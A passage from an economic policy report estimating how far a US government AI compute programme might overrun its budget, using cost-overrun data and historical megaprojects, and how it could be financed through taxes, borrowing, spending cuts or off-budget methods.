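The three bills above are calculated as if everything will cost what its planners expect, but large projects often don't. The best evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and Copenhagen who has collected budgets and final costs since the early 2000s. His database now covers more than 16,000 projects. Some are megaprojects, which are complex and usually cost a billion dollars or more, but many are smaller.

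*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final costs with estimates for 11,011 of these projects, covering 23 types in 126 countries. After adjusting for inflation, 5,596 of them, or 51 percent, cost more than estimated at the final investment decision. Dan Gardner, who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that 8.5 percent of projects finish both on budget and on time, and that 0.5 percent also deliver the promised benefits.

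An older, more famous figure comes from Flyvbjerg's "iron law" in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), which holds that nine out of ten megaprojects overrun. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports the same share for a sample of just 258 transport projects. Overruns look much less common in the newer sample because it is broader and nearly half of it is IT projects. They also vary enormously by project type.

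| Type of project | Average overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 18% | 15% |
| Defence | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

Only 3 percent of nuclear plants finish on or under budget, compared with 61 percent of solar farms, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg 2024). IT projects have large overruns less often than nuclear plants, but those overruns can be extreme. If the 82 percent of IT projects with smaller overruns or none had averaged out exactly on budget, the other 18 percent would need an average overrun of about 400 percent to produce the figure in the table. The British health service's IT system overran by 400–700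 percent. Building projects can also have extreme overruns, as the Sydney Opera House did when it overran by 1,400 percent.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues describe these extremes with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the final cost exceeds *x* times the estimate is proportional to *x* to the power −α. For solar, wind, transmission and pipelines, α is 2.63, so doubling *x* cuts the chance to about a sixth. For the other 19 project types, α is 0.97, so doubling *x* cuts it only to about half. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. Real overruns are finite, if only because a project would eventually be cancelled, but the 54 percent average overrun for those 19 types could still rise sharply if the sample included a few more extreme overruns.

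### Why estimates come out low

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, attributes cost overruns to optimism and deliberate understatement. Planners honestly expect their project to go better than similar ones did, while sponsors quote a low price to improve its chance of approval.

Costs also overrun because governments commit to projects before anyone has settled the design. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish transport investments through successive national plans. Estimates rose by 28 percent on average between early and late planning, but by only 7 percent between the go-ahead and completion. Sweden could cancel projects at formal decision points but almost never did. The real decision came years before the official one, when engineers knew little about the ground or the design. A president who announces a national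 AI project in a speech would make the same kind of early commitment.

Eliasson also doubts that overruns prove bias or dishonesty. Suppose ten laboratories submit honest estimates, some too high and some too low, and the government picks the cheapest. It will tend to pick an estimate that is too low, so the project will overrun even without bias or dishonesty. This is a good objection to Flyvbjerg's explanation, but it doesn't change how much taxpayers pay.

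Other critics, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, object to Flyvbjerg's sample, as TransportXtra reported. They contrast his account with a rival one, in which projects simply change in scope between conception and completion. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018) replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* that the baseline must be consistent and the outliers kept in. Outsiders can't easily settle the argument because the database is not freely accessible, as Välilä (2024) points out in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*.

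Välilä adds that a project can exceed its budget without being a waste. He simulated 1,000 projects with the average cost overrun and benefit shortfall from an earlier version of the data, and 87.5 percent were still worth building. Someone who believes that superintelligence would decide a war will not be deterred by a 50 percent overrun. But the database covers only construction costs, and Välilä's calculations leave out operating costs, which for AI would include replacing the chips.

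### Four first estimates

In June 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, sent Roosevelt a plan for the atomic bomb that needed roughly $90 million for the coming year. That December, the month Fermi's team produced the first controlled chain reaction, Bush guessed that the whole project would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final cost. Nobody yet had a full-sized plant to price or knew which method of making bomb fuel would work, so the Army built plants for several methods at once. A government that backed several routes to AGI as insurance would multiply its costs in the same way.

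Apollo came much closer to its estimate, mainly because NASA's administrator, James Webb, had raised the estimate before giving it to Congress. By the usual account, NASA's engineers told him in 1961 that a Moon landing would cost $10–12 billion, though versions differ on their number, and he told Congress about $20 billion to allow for unforeseen costs. In November 1962 the Bureau of the Budget still expected only $16.4 billion through 1967, according to a NASA history. Before adjusting for inflation, the final cost was 3 percent under Webb's figure by NASA's count and 29 percent over it by the Planetary Society's wider count. It was at least 60 percent over the engineers' figure.

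The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, had no such cushion. Its estimated cost in 1989 was $5.9 billion, according to historians at a meeting reported by the American Physical Society. The Energy Department's 1991 estimate was $8.25 billion, and by June 1993 the total was on course to exceed $11 billion, according to *Federal Research* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Congress cancelled the project that October. By then the country had spent over $2 billion, including money from Texas, as AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) recounts, and the project was about a fifth complete.

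Part of the increase came from redesigning the magnets. The original estimates had also left out about $1.1 billion for detectors, early operations, land and management, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*. The department had counted on foreign money that never came. Congress also limited annual funding, which GAO expected to prolong construction and add $1.6–2.4 billion to the total. Such delays would do more harm to an AI programme than to a collider, because AI hardware, unlike magnets, becomes obsolete in about four years.

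The Human Genome Project is the standard example of a big research programme that cost less than its budget. Its organizers told Congress that reading human DNA would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and take until the end of 2005. They finished in April 2003 for $2.7 billion, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's announcement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003).

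The project certainly finished early, but it is less certain that it saved money. The yearly American budgets that the Department of Energy lists for 1990 to 2003 total $3.7 billion before adjusting for inflation, or a little over $3 billion in 1991 dollars using a general price index. Foreign funders paid more. According to NHGRI's own fact sheet, precise accounting was difficult and $3 billion is about right. It is therefore safer to call the project "on budget" than "under budget", which is still a very good result for work that many scientists had thought impossible on that schedule.

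Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) credits the early finish partly to deliberate spending on better technology. The task was also relatively easy to budget for. There were about 3 billion DNA letters to read, and the organizers could divide them among 20 centres. Everyone could also agree that finished meant nearly complete coverage with fewer than one error per 10,000 letters, whereas nobody has an equivalent specification for AGI.

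### Missing the target without overspending

Governments have also funded advanced computing before, with results that an overrun statistic would not capture. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, tried to build computers that used many processors in parallel to reason by logical inference. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

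According to Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, the project produced machines that hardly anyone wanted, even after the ministry gave the software away. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) defends it as basic research that was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. The project also trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, according to a 1992 *New York Times* article that Thayer Watkins reproduces. These benefits were real but modest for a project that had frightened foreign governments into responding.

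The United States responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It was a ten-year, billion-dollar plan for machine intelligence with three military showpieces: an assistant for fighter pilots, software to manage naval battles and a robotic army vehicle, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, understood that "technology base" meant little to outsiders and that getting a bigger computing budget required promising specific applications by set dates, as the Good Science Project recounts.

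The Strategic Computing Initiative ended in 1993 after spending about $1 billion, as planned. It met some specific targets but missed its overall goals, according to the website AIWS. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI* suggests that many of those goals were out of reach at the time, whatever DARPA did. A research programme with a capped budget can hardly overrun, so when the work turns out to be harder than expected, the country spends the same money and gets less than it was promised.

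### A forecast for AI

Flyvbjerg's remedy for bad estimates is reference-class forecasting, which predicts a project's cost from the record of similar ones. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who concluded in 1979 that forecasters go wrong by concentrating on a single figure and ignoring how similar cases turned out. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) sets out three steps:

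1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out the distribution of their results, such as how many overran and by how much.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate.

The planner can then set the budget according to how much risk of exceeding it the government will accept. For example, a budget with an 80 percent chance of covering the cost equals the estimate plus the overrun that 80 percent of the earlier projects stayed within.

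Eliasson cites evidence that the method has reduced overruns in Britain. He also warns that adding the same percentage to every estimate doesn't help a government choose better projects, and that generous reserves may tempt contractors to use them up.

The first step is the hardest for AI because data centres are not among Flyvbjerg's 23 project types. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) reviewed 775 projects outside the United States and found reports of serious setbacks at 12 percent of them, but that figure counts trouble finding customers as well as delays and cancellations. The alternative is to split the build-out into parts that resemble types of project with a track record.

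Most of the money would go on repeatable modules. Identical servers are grouped into racks, halls and campuses, much as solar cells are grouped into panels and farms. Gas turbines, batteries and power lines are fairly standard too. The bills above are based on the assumption that servers and networking take about 65 percent of construction spending. If they overran by 12 percent, the average for Flyvbjerg's modular projects, and everything else overran by 58 percent, like ordinary buildings, the total would be 0.65 × 1.12 + 0.35 × 1.58 = 1.28 times the estimate.

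That may be too optimistic, because prices are uncertain even for standard equipment. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground at $35–60 billion. A planner who budgeted Epoch AI's $38 billion and paid $60 billion would be 58 percent over budget. Most of the projects behind Flyvbjerg's figures were also too small to affect the price of what they bought, whereas a large state programme could drive up the price of the chips it needs.

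Delay also adds to the cost. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, but the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. In Berg and Ho's plan, $195 billion of each year's $244 billion goes on hardware. If those chips last four years and sit without power for the first, about $49 billion of their value is lost. That loss equals a 20 percent overrun on the year's budget, but it would not appear in the construction accounts.

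Other parts would be closer to first-of-a-kind engineering: new reactor designs, a campus larger than any yet built, and buildings meant to keep out foreign intelligence services. The method starts to fail for these parts. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late* (2018) says it doesn't apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs. Fusion planners have begun using it anyway, although *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) acknowledges that there is no fleet of past fusion plants to compare with. The search for new algorithms, and for ways to make advanced AI safe, is even harder to price, and any multiplier for that work would be a guess.

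Subject to those limits, suppose an administration promises Congress the machine that Berg and Ho described, for $244 billion a year over three years. The low case below treats the whole programme as modular, the middle case uses the average overrun for Flyvbjerg's 19 other types, and the high case uses that of the average nuclear plant. The last column shows the result if Congress refuses to pay more, assuming that computing shrinks in proportion.

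| | Multiplier | Cost per year | Cost over three years | Training run if the budget stays at $244 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.12 | $273 billion | $820 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Middle | 1.54 | $376 billion | $1.13 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| High | 2.20 | $537 billion | $1.61 trillion | 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

A programme that copied data centres companies already know how to build would probably cost between the low and middle cases, perhaps near the multiplier of 1.28 calculated above, or $312 billion a year. The middle case is more realistic for a programme announced before anyone has designed it, since the $244 billion is not an engineering estimate. Costs could also exceed the high case. The atomic bomb's multiplier was about five, which here would mean $1.2 trillion a year, though Congress would presumably cancel the project long before costs reached that level,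 as it did with the Super Collider.

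## Would it be paid for by taxes, debt or cuts?

The Treasury could pay for an AI programme only by raising taxes straight away, borrowing, creating money, or spending less on something else. Governments usually mix these, but two recent European decisions on defence spending each relied on one method. Germany changed its constitution so that it could borrow for military spending above 1 percent of GDP. Britain plans to pay for a defence increase of 0.2 percent of GDP by cutting foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income, according to the Center for Global Development.

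Borrowing mostly delays the other three, because the government has to pay interest and eventually repay or refinance the debt. Money creation is the least visible. The central bank buys government bonds with new money, and if the economy is already busy, prices rise. People who hold cash or fixed-interest bonds can then buy less with their savings, much as if the government had taxed them, although no legislature voted for it.

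### When borrowing makes sense

The usual case for borrowing, known as tax smoothing, goes back to a 1979 paper by the economist Robert Barro. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and as a rough rule, doubling the tax rate quadruples the harm. A slightly higher tax for a long time therefore does less harm than a much higher tax for a short time.

Suppose taxes take 20 percent of national income, and a war costs an extra 10 percent a year for five years. The government could tax 30 percent during the war and then go back to 20, or it could borrow and tax 21 percent for fifty years. If we ignore interest, both plans raise the same amount. If we measure each year's harm by the square of the tax rate, the war tax adds 5 × (30² − 20²) = 2,500 units, while the long, low tax adds 50 × (21² − 20²) = 2,050, so borrowing avoids 18 percent of the added harm.

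This doesn't work for a permanent increase in spending, because taxes must eventually rise by the full amount anyway and waiting only adds interest. Barro's reasoning therefore favours debt for short surges and taxes for lasting ones. But in a 1983 model by Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey, the government borrows for any military surge, however long, and bondholders bear much of the cost through lower returns (Marzian and Trebesch, *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup*, 2025). Lenders who expected this would presumably demand higher interest.

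An AI programme on the scale of NASA's peak budget would cost 0.8 percent of GDP a year. If it lasted five years, raising taxes to cover it during those years would add 5 × (20.8² − 20²) = 163 units of harm. Spreading the tax over fifty years would add 160, a saving of less than 2 percent. Tax smoothing, though a strong reason to borrow for a world war, is therefore almost no reason to borrow for a programme of this size. Better reasons are speed, since Congress may take years to agree on a tax, and the hope that the programme will eventually pay for itself.

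It is also unclear whether the programme would be temporary. The Kiel Institute's *Guns and Growth*, a review by the economist Ethan Ilzetzki, advises European governments to borrow for temporary military spending and for the build-up to a permanent increase, because buying equipment costs more than servicing it. The top-up to private AI spending described earlier would likewise begin with three years of construction, followed by lower annual upkeep costs. On Ilzetzki's reasoning, the government could borrow for the construction but should plan to fund the upkeep from taxes. A state developer that had to keep pace with private rivals would need more money every year and might never reach the cheaper upkeep stage.

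### What governments did when they rearmed

The longest record of how governments pay for sudden surges in spending comes from military budgets. In *Guns and Butter*, Marzian and Trebesch (2026) collected the central government budgets of 20 countries from 1870 to 2022 and identified 114 military spending booms. In an earlier version, they counted a boom as starting when military spending as a share of GDP grew by at least 6.8 percent a year for two years in a row. A country that went from 2 percent of GDP to 2.14 and then 2.29 would just qualify. The boom ended once the share had stopped growing for two years. Outside the world wars, a typical boom lasted five years and added about 1.5 percent of GDP to military spending.

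Governments paid for wartime booms in military spending mainly with debt, and for peacetime booms with a more even mix of debt and taxes. Marzian and Trebesch found little evidence that governments cut social spending. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that non-military spending grew on average during booms and that governments relied more on debt for larger booms.

The debt later fell, but taxes stayed high for 15 years or more. According to the Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025), tax revenues were still 20–30 percent above their original level more than a decade after a boom began, and top tax rates were about 15 percentage points higher. Governments seldom fully repealed a new tax. Even neutral Switzerland and Sweden raised taxes to arm themselves during the world wars.

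Some of that increase would probably have happened without the booms. Taxes rose in most rich countries during the twentieth century as more people gained the vote and governments built welfare states. In earlier work, Marzian and Trebesch got similar results on financing after controlling for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them at once. But a war can also change what voters want from the state, and that effect is hard to separate from the cost of the weapons.

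Chapter 2 of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) covers a wider group of countries over a shorter period, with 164 economies since 1946. It defines a boom as a rise of at least 1 percent of GDP in the two-year average of defence spending, lasting until defence spending's share of GDP begins to fall. It identifies 215 booms, which on average lasted more than two and a half years and added 2.7 percent of GDP to defence spending.

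On average, larger deficits covered about two-thirds of the extra spending, but the mix varied widely. Deficits were the main source of money in 39 percent of booms, higher revenue in 35 percent and cuts elsewhere in 26 percent. Governments also behaved roughly as Barro would have recommended. They paid for the average temporary boom entirely with deficits over its first three years, whereas higher revenue covered about half the cost of permanent ones.

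Three years after a military spending boom began, government debt had risen by about 7 percent of GDP more than in countries that weren't rearming. Almost all of that came from wartime booms, meaning those close to a conflict on the country's own soil. Debt rose by about 14 percent of GDP in wartime booms and, on average, did not rise in peacetime ones. Balima, Bebee and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Spending*, the annexes to the chapter, count 99 of the 215 booms as wartime. A 14-point rise in those 99 and none in the others would average 6.4 points, close to the reported 7. The 7 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to a peacetime AI programme, which has more in common with the peacetime booms.

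### Did they cut social spending?

Marzian and Trebesch say that societies usually raise military spending without cutting social spending. The IMF's economists say their own results agree, since the average across all booms shows no clear cut. The IMF does report substantial cuts to social protection, health and education in wartime, and in the quarter or so of booms that governments paid for mainly by spending less on other things. In that last group, spending on everything except defence and interest fell by more than 20 percent within three years, after adjusting for inflation, and social spending fell by about 1 percent of GDP.

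That result follows partly from how the IMF sorted the booms, because it put a boom in this group when governments had made room for it in other spending. But the result does show that governments, on average, chose to cut spending on hospitals and schools rather than protect it and cut something else.

The two studies also cover different countries and periods. Emerging and developing economies, which often find it harder to borrow, had 88 percent of the booms in the IMF's data. In advanced economies that paid mainly through cuts, social spending fell by only about 7 percent. The IMF's data on social spending start in 1980, while Marzian and Trebesch go back to 1870. Central governments then spent so little on welfare that there was not much to cut. A boom today would compete with far larger health and pension budgets.

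The different definitions of a boom probably matter less. When Balima and colleagues applied Marzian and Trebesch's method to the IMF's data, they found 329 booms instead of 215, but non-defence spending still fell in wartime and rose slightly in peacetime.

*How governments finance and defund military spending* (Bolouri, Lohse and Qari, 2026) measured ordinary increases in military spending as well as booms, in 167 countries. On average, deficits covered 62 percent of each increase, taxes 20 percent and civilian cuts 18 percent. In a typical boom of 1.5 percent of GDP, civilian cuts of that share would total 0.27 percent of GDP, or about 0.05 percent a year over five years, which would be easy to miss.

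How governments raised the money depended heavily on how much debt they already had. Those with low debt borrowed 75 percent of it, while those with high debt borrowed about 41 percent and got 33 percent from taxes and 26 percent from cuts to civilian spending.

When the military share fell by 10 percentage points, the civilian share rose by 5, but when the military share rose by 10 points, the civilian share fell by less than 2. A country that raised its military share by 10 points and then cut it by 10 would therefore end up with a civilian share more than 3 points higher than when it started. This is a "ratchet", in which the state grows for an emergency and afterwards keeps part of the money for other uses. People who want a larger civilian budget might welcome that, but those who voted for a five-year AI programme and a five-year tax would have reason to feel misled.

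### Three American wars

The United States has tried several of these methods. In the Second World War, military spending exceeded a third of GDP, far too much to raise through taxes alone. Congress extended the income tax to ordinary workers, and the number of people paying it rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million by 1945. From 1943 employers withheld the tax from wages, so the Treasury received the money as people earned it instead of the following year.

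Even so, taxes covered a little under half of the war's cost. The government borrowed most of the rest, partly by selling war bonds to about 85 million Americans. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, helped by creating money to buy bonds and keep interest rates low. Federal debt held by the public, which excludes what the government owes to its own trust funds, reached a record of about 106 percent of GDP in 1946. Consumer prices then rose by about a third between 1945 and 1948, as wartime price controls ended, so people who had bought bonds out of patriotism got back money worth much less. The mass income tax and withholding continued after the war.

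President Harry Truman wanted to pay for the Korean War as it was fought. Congress passed three major tax increases in 1950 and 1951, while military spending rose from about 5 to 14 percent of GDP. According to Marzian and Trebesch, the average tax rate on capital, such as company profits, rose by more than 10 percentage points to 62 percent, and the rate on labour rose from 16 to 20 percent. The government ran a surplus in the first year of the war, and the national debt kept shrinking as a share of GDP.

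Truman's policy was prudent, but it left people worse off than borrowing would have, according to a 1997 study by the economist Lee Ohanian. He used a model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened if the government had paid for each war the way it paid for the other. In the model, taxing for the Second World War as heavily as for Korea would have made output and living standards much lower. The result depends partly on the choice of tax, since a 62 percent rate on capital discourages investment just when a country needs more factories. It also depends on the size of the spending, as the tax-smoothing example suggests. Military spending rose by about 9 percent of GDP during the Korean War, more than ten times the size of the AI programme considered here.

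The Vietnam War is closer in size. Military spending rose by about 2 percent of GDP between 1965 and 1968, while President Lyndon Johnson was expanding his Great Society programmes in health care, education and poverty reduction. His economic advisers wanted a tax increase by early 1966. Johnson feared that a tax debate would give Congress an excuse to cut the Great Society, and he did not propose one until January 1967. In June 1968 Congress passed a 10 percent surtax on income tax bills but demanded $6 billion of spending cuts in return, so the delay did not protect his domestic programmes for long.

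By then the economy was overheating. Inflation rose from less than 2 percent in 1965 to more than 4 percent in 1968, and it kept rising in 1969 despite the surtax. One common explanation is that households knew the tax was temporary and dipped into their savings to pay it. The war was only one cause of the inflation. The Great Society also added to demand, and the Federal Reserve could have raised interest rates sooner. Still, Vietnam shows that even a modest surge in spending can push up inflation if the economy has little spare capacity. An AI programme would compete for engineers, turbines and chips that are already scarce.

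### How much room does the United States have?

The deficit that finally moved Congress to act in 1968 was a little under 3 percent of GDP. In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the deficit was about 6 percent. The government spent $7.4 trillion and collected $5.4 trillion (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*). Interest cost $1.05 trillion, or nearly a fifth of revenue. Total federal debt was more than $40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

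The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's official forecaster, expects debt held by the public to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036, well above the 1946 record. *By the Numbers* (2026), the CBO report with this forecast, also projects that yearly interest will double to $2.1 trillion. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* extends the debt projection to 2056, when debt would reach 175 percent of GDP.

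These projections may be too optimistic because they date from February, when borrowing was cheaper. The interest rate on ten-year Treasury bonds began the year in the low 4 percent range and reached 5.29 percent in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026). It was 5.06 percent in early December, 24/7 Wall St. reported. If rates stayed 1 percentage point above the budget office's forecast, debt would reach 222 percent of GDP by 2056, according to Ma's *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge* (2026).

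Most governments in the historical studies probably had stronger finances when they started. The IMF found that defence spending tends to rise after the economy and government revenue have grown, which suggests that many countries rearm when they can afford to. A programme launched now would begin with a 6 percent deficit, even though there is no recession or world war.

### What five years of borrowing would cost

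At 0.8 percent of GDP, an AI programme would be less than a third of the size of the IMF's average boom and half the size of the average peacetime boom in advanced economies, which was 1.6 percent of GDP. It would fall short of the 1 percent minimum in the IMF's main definition of a boom. But it would add about 30 percent to the American defence budget.

The table shows the effect of borrowing the whole cost from fiscal 2027 to 2031. The CBO figures imply GDP of $33.3 trillion in 2027 and growth, including inflation, of about 3.8 percent a year after that. The calculation uses the December rate of 5.06 percent and assumes the government borrows at the end of each year and also borrows to pay the interest.

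| Fiscal year | Spending on the programme | Programme debt at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $266 billion | $266 billion |
| 2028 | $277 billion | $557 billion |
| 2029 | $287 billion | $872 billion |
| 2030 | $298 billion | $1.21 trillion |
| 2031 | $310 billion | $1.59 trillion |

By the end of 2031 the government would have spent $1.44 trillion on the programme and about $150 billion on interest. The debt would equal 4.1 percent of GDP and cost about $80 billion a year in interest, or about $65 billion if rates fell back to 4.2 percent. If the programme cost 54 percent more than planned, the middle case in the forecast above, the debt would be $2.4 trillion and the interest about $125 billion a year.

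This would add little to an already large debt. If the government kept borrowing to pay the interest, total debt in 2036 would be about 124.5 percent of GDP instead of 120. Supporters could fairly say that a country willing to let its debt rise by 20 percent of GDP for ordinary spending can borrow another 4 or 5 percent for something they consider vital.

But new borrowing can also raise the interest rate on the rest of the debt. The budget office estimates that rates 1.5 percentage points above its forecast would add $6 trillion to deficits through 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (2026). If the effect is proportional, a rise of 0.1 points would add about $400 billion, more than a quarter of the programme's own cost. Nobody knows whether an extra $266 billion a year would raise rates that much when the government already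 borrows $2 trillion, but the estimate should allow for it.

The other risk is that the programme doesn't end on time. In 112 of the IMF's 215 booms, defence spending had not returned to its old share of GDP ten years later. If an AI programme continued through 2036 and the government borrowed all the money, the debt would reach $3.9 trillion, or 8.4 percent of GDP, with interest of about $200 billion a year.

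Raising taxes, as Truman did for Korea, would avoid the interest. Congress would need to raise total federal tax revenue by about 5 percent, a noticeable increase but much smaller than the one for Korea. Paying through cuts would be harder, because most federal money goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest. Congress votes each year on about $981 billion of civilian spending, including research, education and housing, and the programme would take 27 percent of it.

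Congress would probably mix the methods. If it followed the average of the high-debt countries studied by Bolouri and colleagues, about $110 billion of the 2027 bill would come from borrowing, $90 billion from new taxes and $70 billion from civilian cuts. The United States can probably borrow more than that average implies, because investors around the world want dollar bonds. But the Genesis Mission already seems to rely largely on redirected science funding, so cuts to other research may come sooner than the history of rearmament suggests.

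Marzian and Trebesch warn that a government can also be too careful with money. In the 1930s, Britain had debt above 150 percent of GDP and unemployment above 10 percent. Its Treasury insisted on balanced budgets and repeatedly refused urgent military requests, leaving the country poorly prepared for war in 1939. This is a good argument for borrowing once a threat is clear. It supports an AI programme only if a rival is close to a decisive lead and the programme would prevent that lead, and both points are disputed.

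### Can a data centre pay its own debts?

Unlike a tank, an AI programme could earn money if the government rented out computing power or sold access to a model. If the government borrows to buy something that keeps its value and earns more than the interest, taxpayers are no worse off. In that case, the evidence from military budgets would overstate the cost of an AI programme.

The comparison with weapons holds fairly well if the government subsidizes data centres that companies own, because it gets no rent or shares, only whatever extra tax the companies pay. Buying a developer for $1.3 trillion is different, because the state would own a business. At an interest rate of 5.06 percent, the company would have to earn the state about $66 billion a year to cover the interest, and a company that is still losing money would earn it nothing for now.

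A state that built its own data centres would need customers to pay about $270–350 billion a year to break even. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1.44 trillion would buy about 38 gigawatts. Running the sites and replacing worn-out equipment would cost roughly $190–270 billion a year, on the same assumptions as the bills above, and interest would account for the rest.

The equipment also wears out much faster than most things governments borrow for. A bridge can last for decades after the government has repaid the bonds that funded it. If the government issues a ten-year bond to buy chips that last four years, it will still owe the money for six years after scrapping them.

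A programme could also pay for itself by growing the economy and so raising tax revenue. Federal taxes take about 17 percent of GDP, so covering $80 billion of interest would require about $470 billion of extra output a year, or 1.2 percent of GDP in 2031. That is conceivable if AI is as useful as its supporters expect, but the extra output would have to come on top of any growth that private AI companies would have produced without the programme.

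Earning money also conflicts with winning a race against rivals. A civilian programme like the one Chessen and Martell propose could sell its services widely, but a secret project that kept its best models from rivals would have little to sell. Taxpayers would then have to repay its debts, as they repaid the debts for tanks and bombers.

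## Could it be financed outside the ordinary budget?

An AI programme on NASA's scale would need about $266 billion in 2027, and a government that already borrows $2 trillion a year may prefer to fund it outside the ordinary budget. Governments have paid for roads, railways, factories and vaccines while keeping much of the cost out of annual spending votes. These methods change when taxpayers pay and how much risk they take, but someone still has to bear the loss if the project fails.

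### Six ways to pay for a large project

| Method | How the money flows | Who loses if the project fails | Who gains if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User charge | Users pay a tax reserved for the project | Users, and taxpayers if the charge raises too little | Users |
| Land grants and government bonds | The state gives the builder land and lends it bonds to sell | Taxpayers and private lenders | The builder's owners and nearby landowners |
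| Loan guarantee | Lenders fund the project, and the state repays them if the borrower can't | Taxpayers | The borrower's shareholders |
| Shared costs | The state and a group of companies each pay part | Both | The companies and their customers |
| Advance purchase | The state agrees to buy a product before it exists | The developer, or taxpayers if they paid up front | The developer and the public |
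| Private finance | Investors and banks pay, then collect from customers | Shareholders and lenders | Shareholders and customers |

Drivers paid for most of the American interstate highways. In 1956 Congress created the Highway Trust Fund, which received the federal fuel tax and paid 90 percent of the cost of each interstate. The estimated cost of the network grew from about $27 billion in the mid-1950s to $129 billion in 1991, partly because of inflation. For decades, rising traffic and a higher tax brought in enough money to cover it. But Congress has not raised the tax, which is 18.4 cents a gallon, since 1993. Since 2008 it has moved about $275 billion of general revenue into the fund, so people who don't drive now help to pay.

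The AI equivalent would be a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill their customers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic's sales were running at nearly $47 billion a year in May 2026. OpenAI expected sales of $30 billion for the year, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). A 10 percent tax on both companies' sales would raise about $8 billion, or 3 percent of what the programme needs. Customers could also avoid the tax by switching to free models, whereas drivers had no untaxed alternative.

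Congress supported the first transcontinental railroad, finished in 1869, with land and credit. For each mile of track the builders received government bonds worth $16,000 to $48,000, depending on the terrain, which they sold to investors and had to repay after 30 years. From 1864 they also received 12,800 acres a mile, much of it the territory of Native nations. Directors of the Union Pacific owned shares in its construction company, Crédit Mobilier, which charged the railroad far more than the work cost, so they could get rich even if the railroad failed. The Union Pacific went bankrupt in 1893, but the government recovered its loans with interest in settlements later that decade. Land is a small part of the cost of a data centre, so a federal site would be worth most to a developer if it came with a grid connection.

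The Energy Department's two most famous loans went to Tesla and the solar panel maker Solyndra. Solyndra received a $535 million guarantee in 2009 and failed two years later, and taxpayers lost nearly all of the money. Tesla borrowed $465 million in 2010 and repaid it nine years early. The department had negotiated rights to buy about 3 million Tesla shares at a low price, but the early repayment canceled those rights, which would have been worth roughly $250 million at the time. Taxpayers bore Solyndra's loss but received only interest from Tesla's success. Across all its clean-energy loans, the department reported about $780 million of losses and $810 million of interest by late 2014, roughly breaking even before the government's own borrowing costs.

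When companies share the cost with the government, they also risk their own money. In 1987 American chip companies founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve manufacturing methods, because Japanese rivals were overtaking them. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year until 1996, and the members matched it. American firms regained the lead in world chip sales around 1993, though a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and Intel's processors probably also helped. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1996 that members had cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year, apparently because they no longer duplicated each other's work. Savings that large suggest the companies could have paid for the consortium themselves. In the Genesis Mission, outside partners have pledged about 14 percent of the combined funding, compared with half at SEMATECH.

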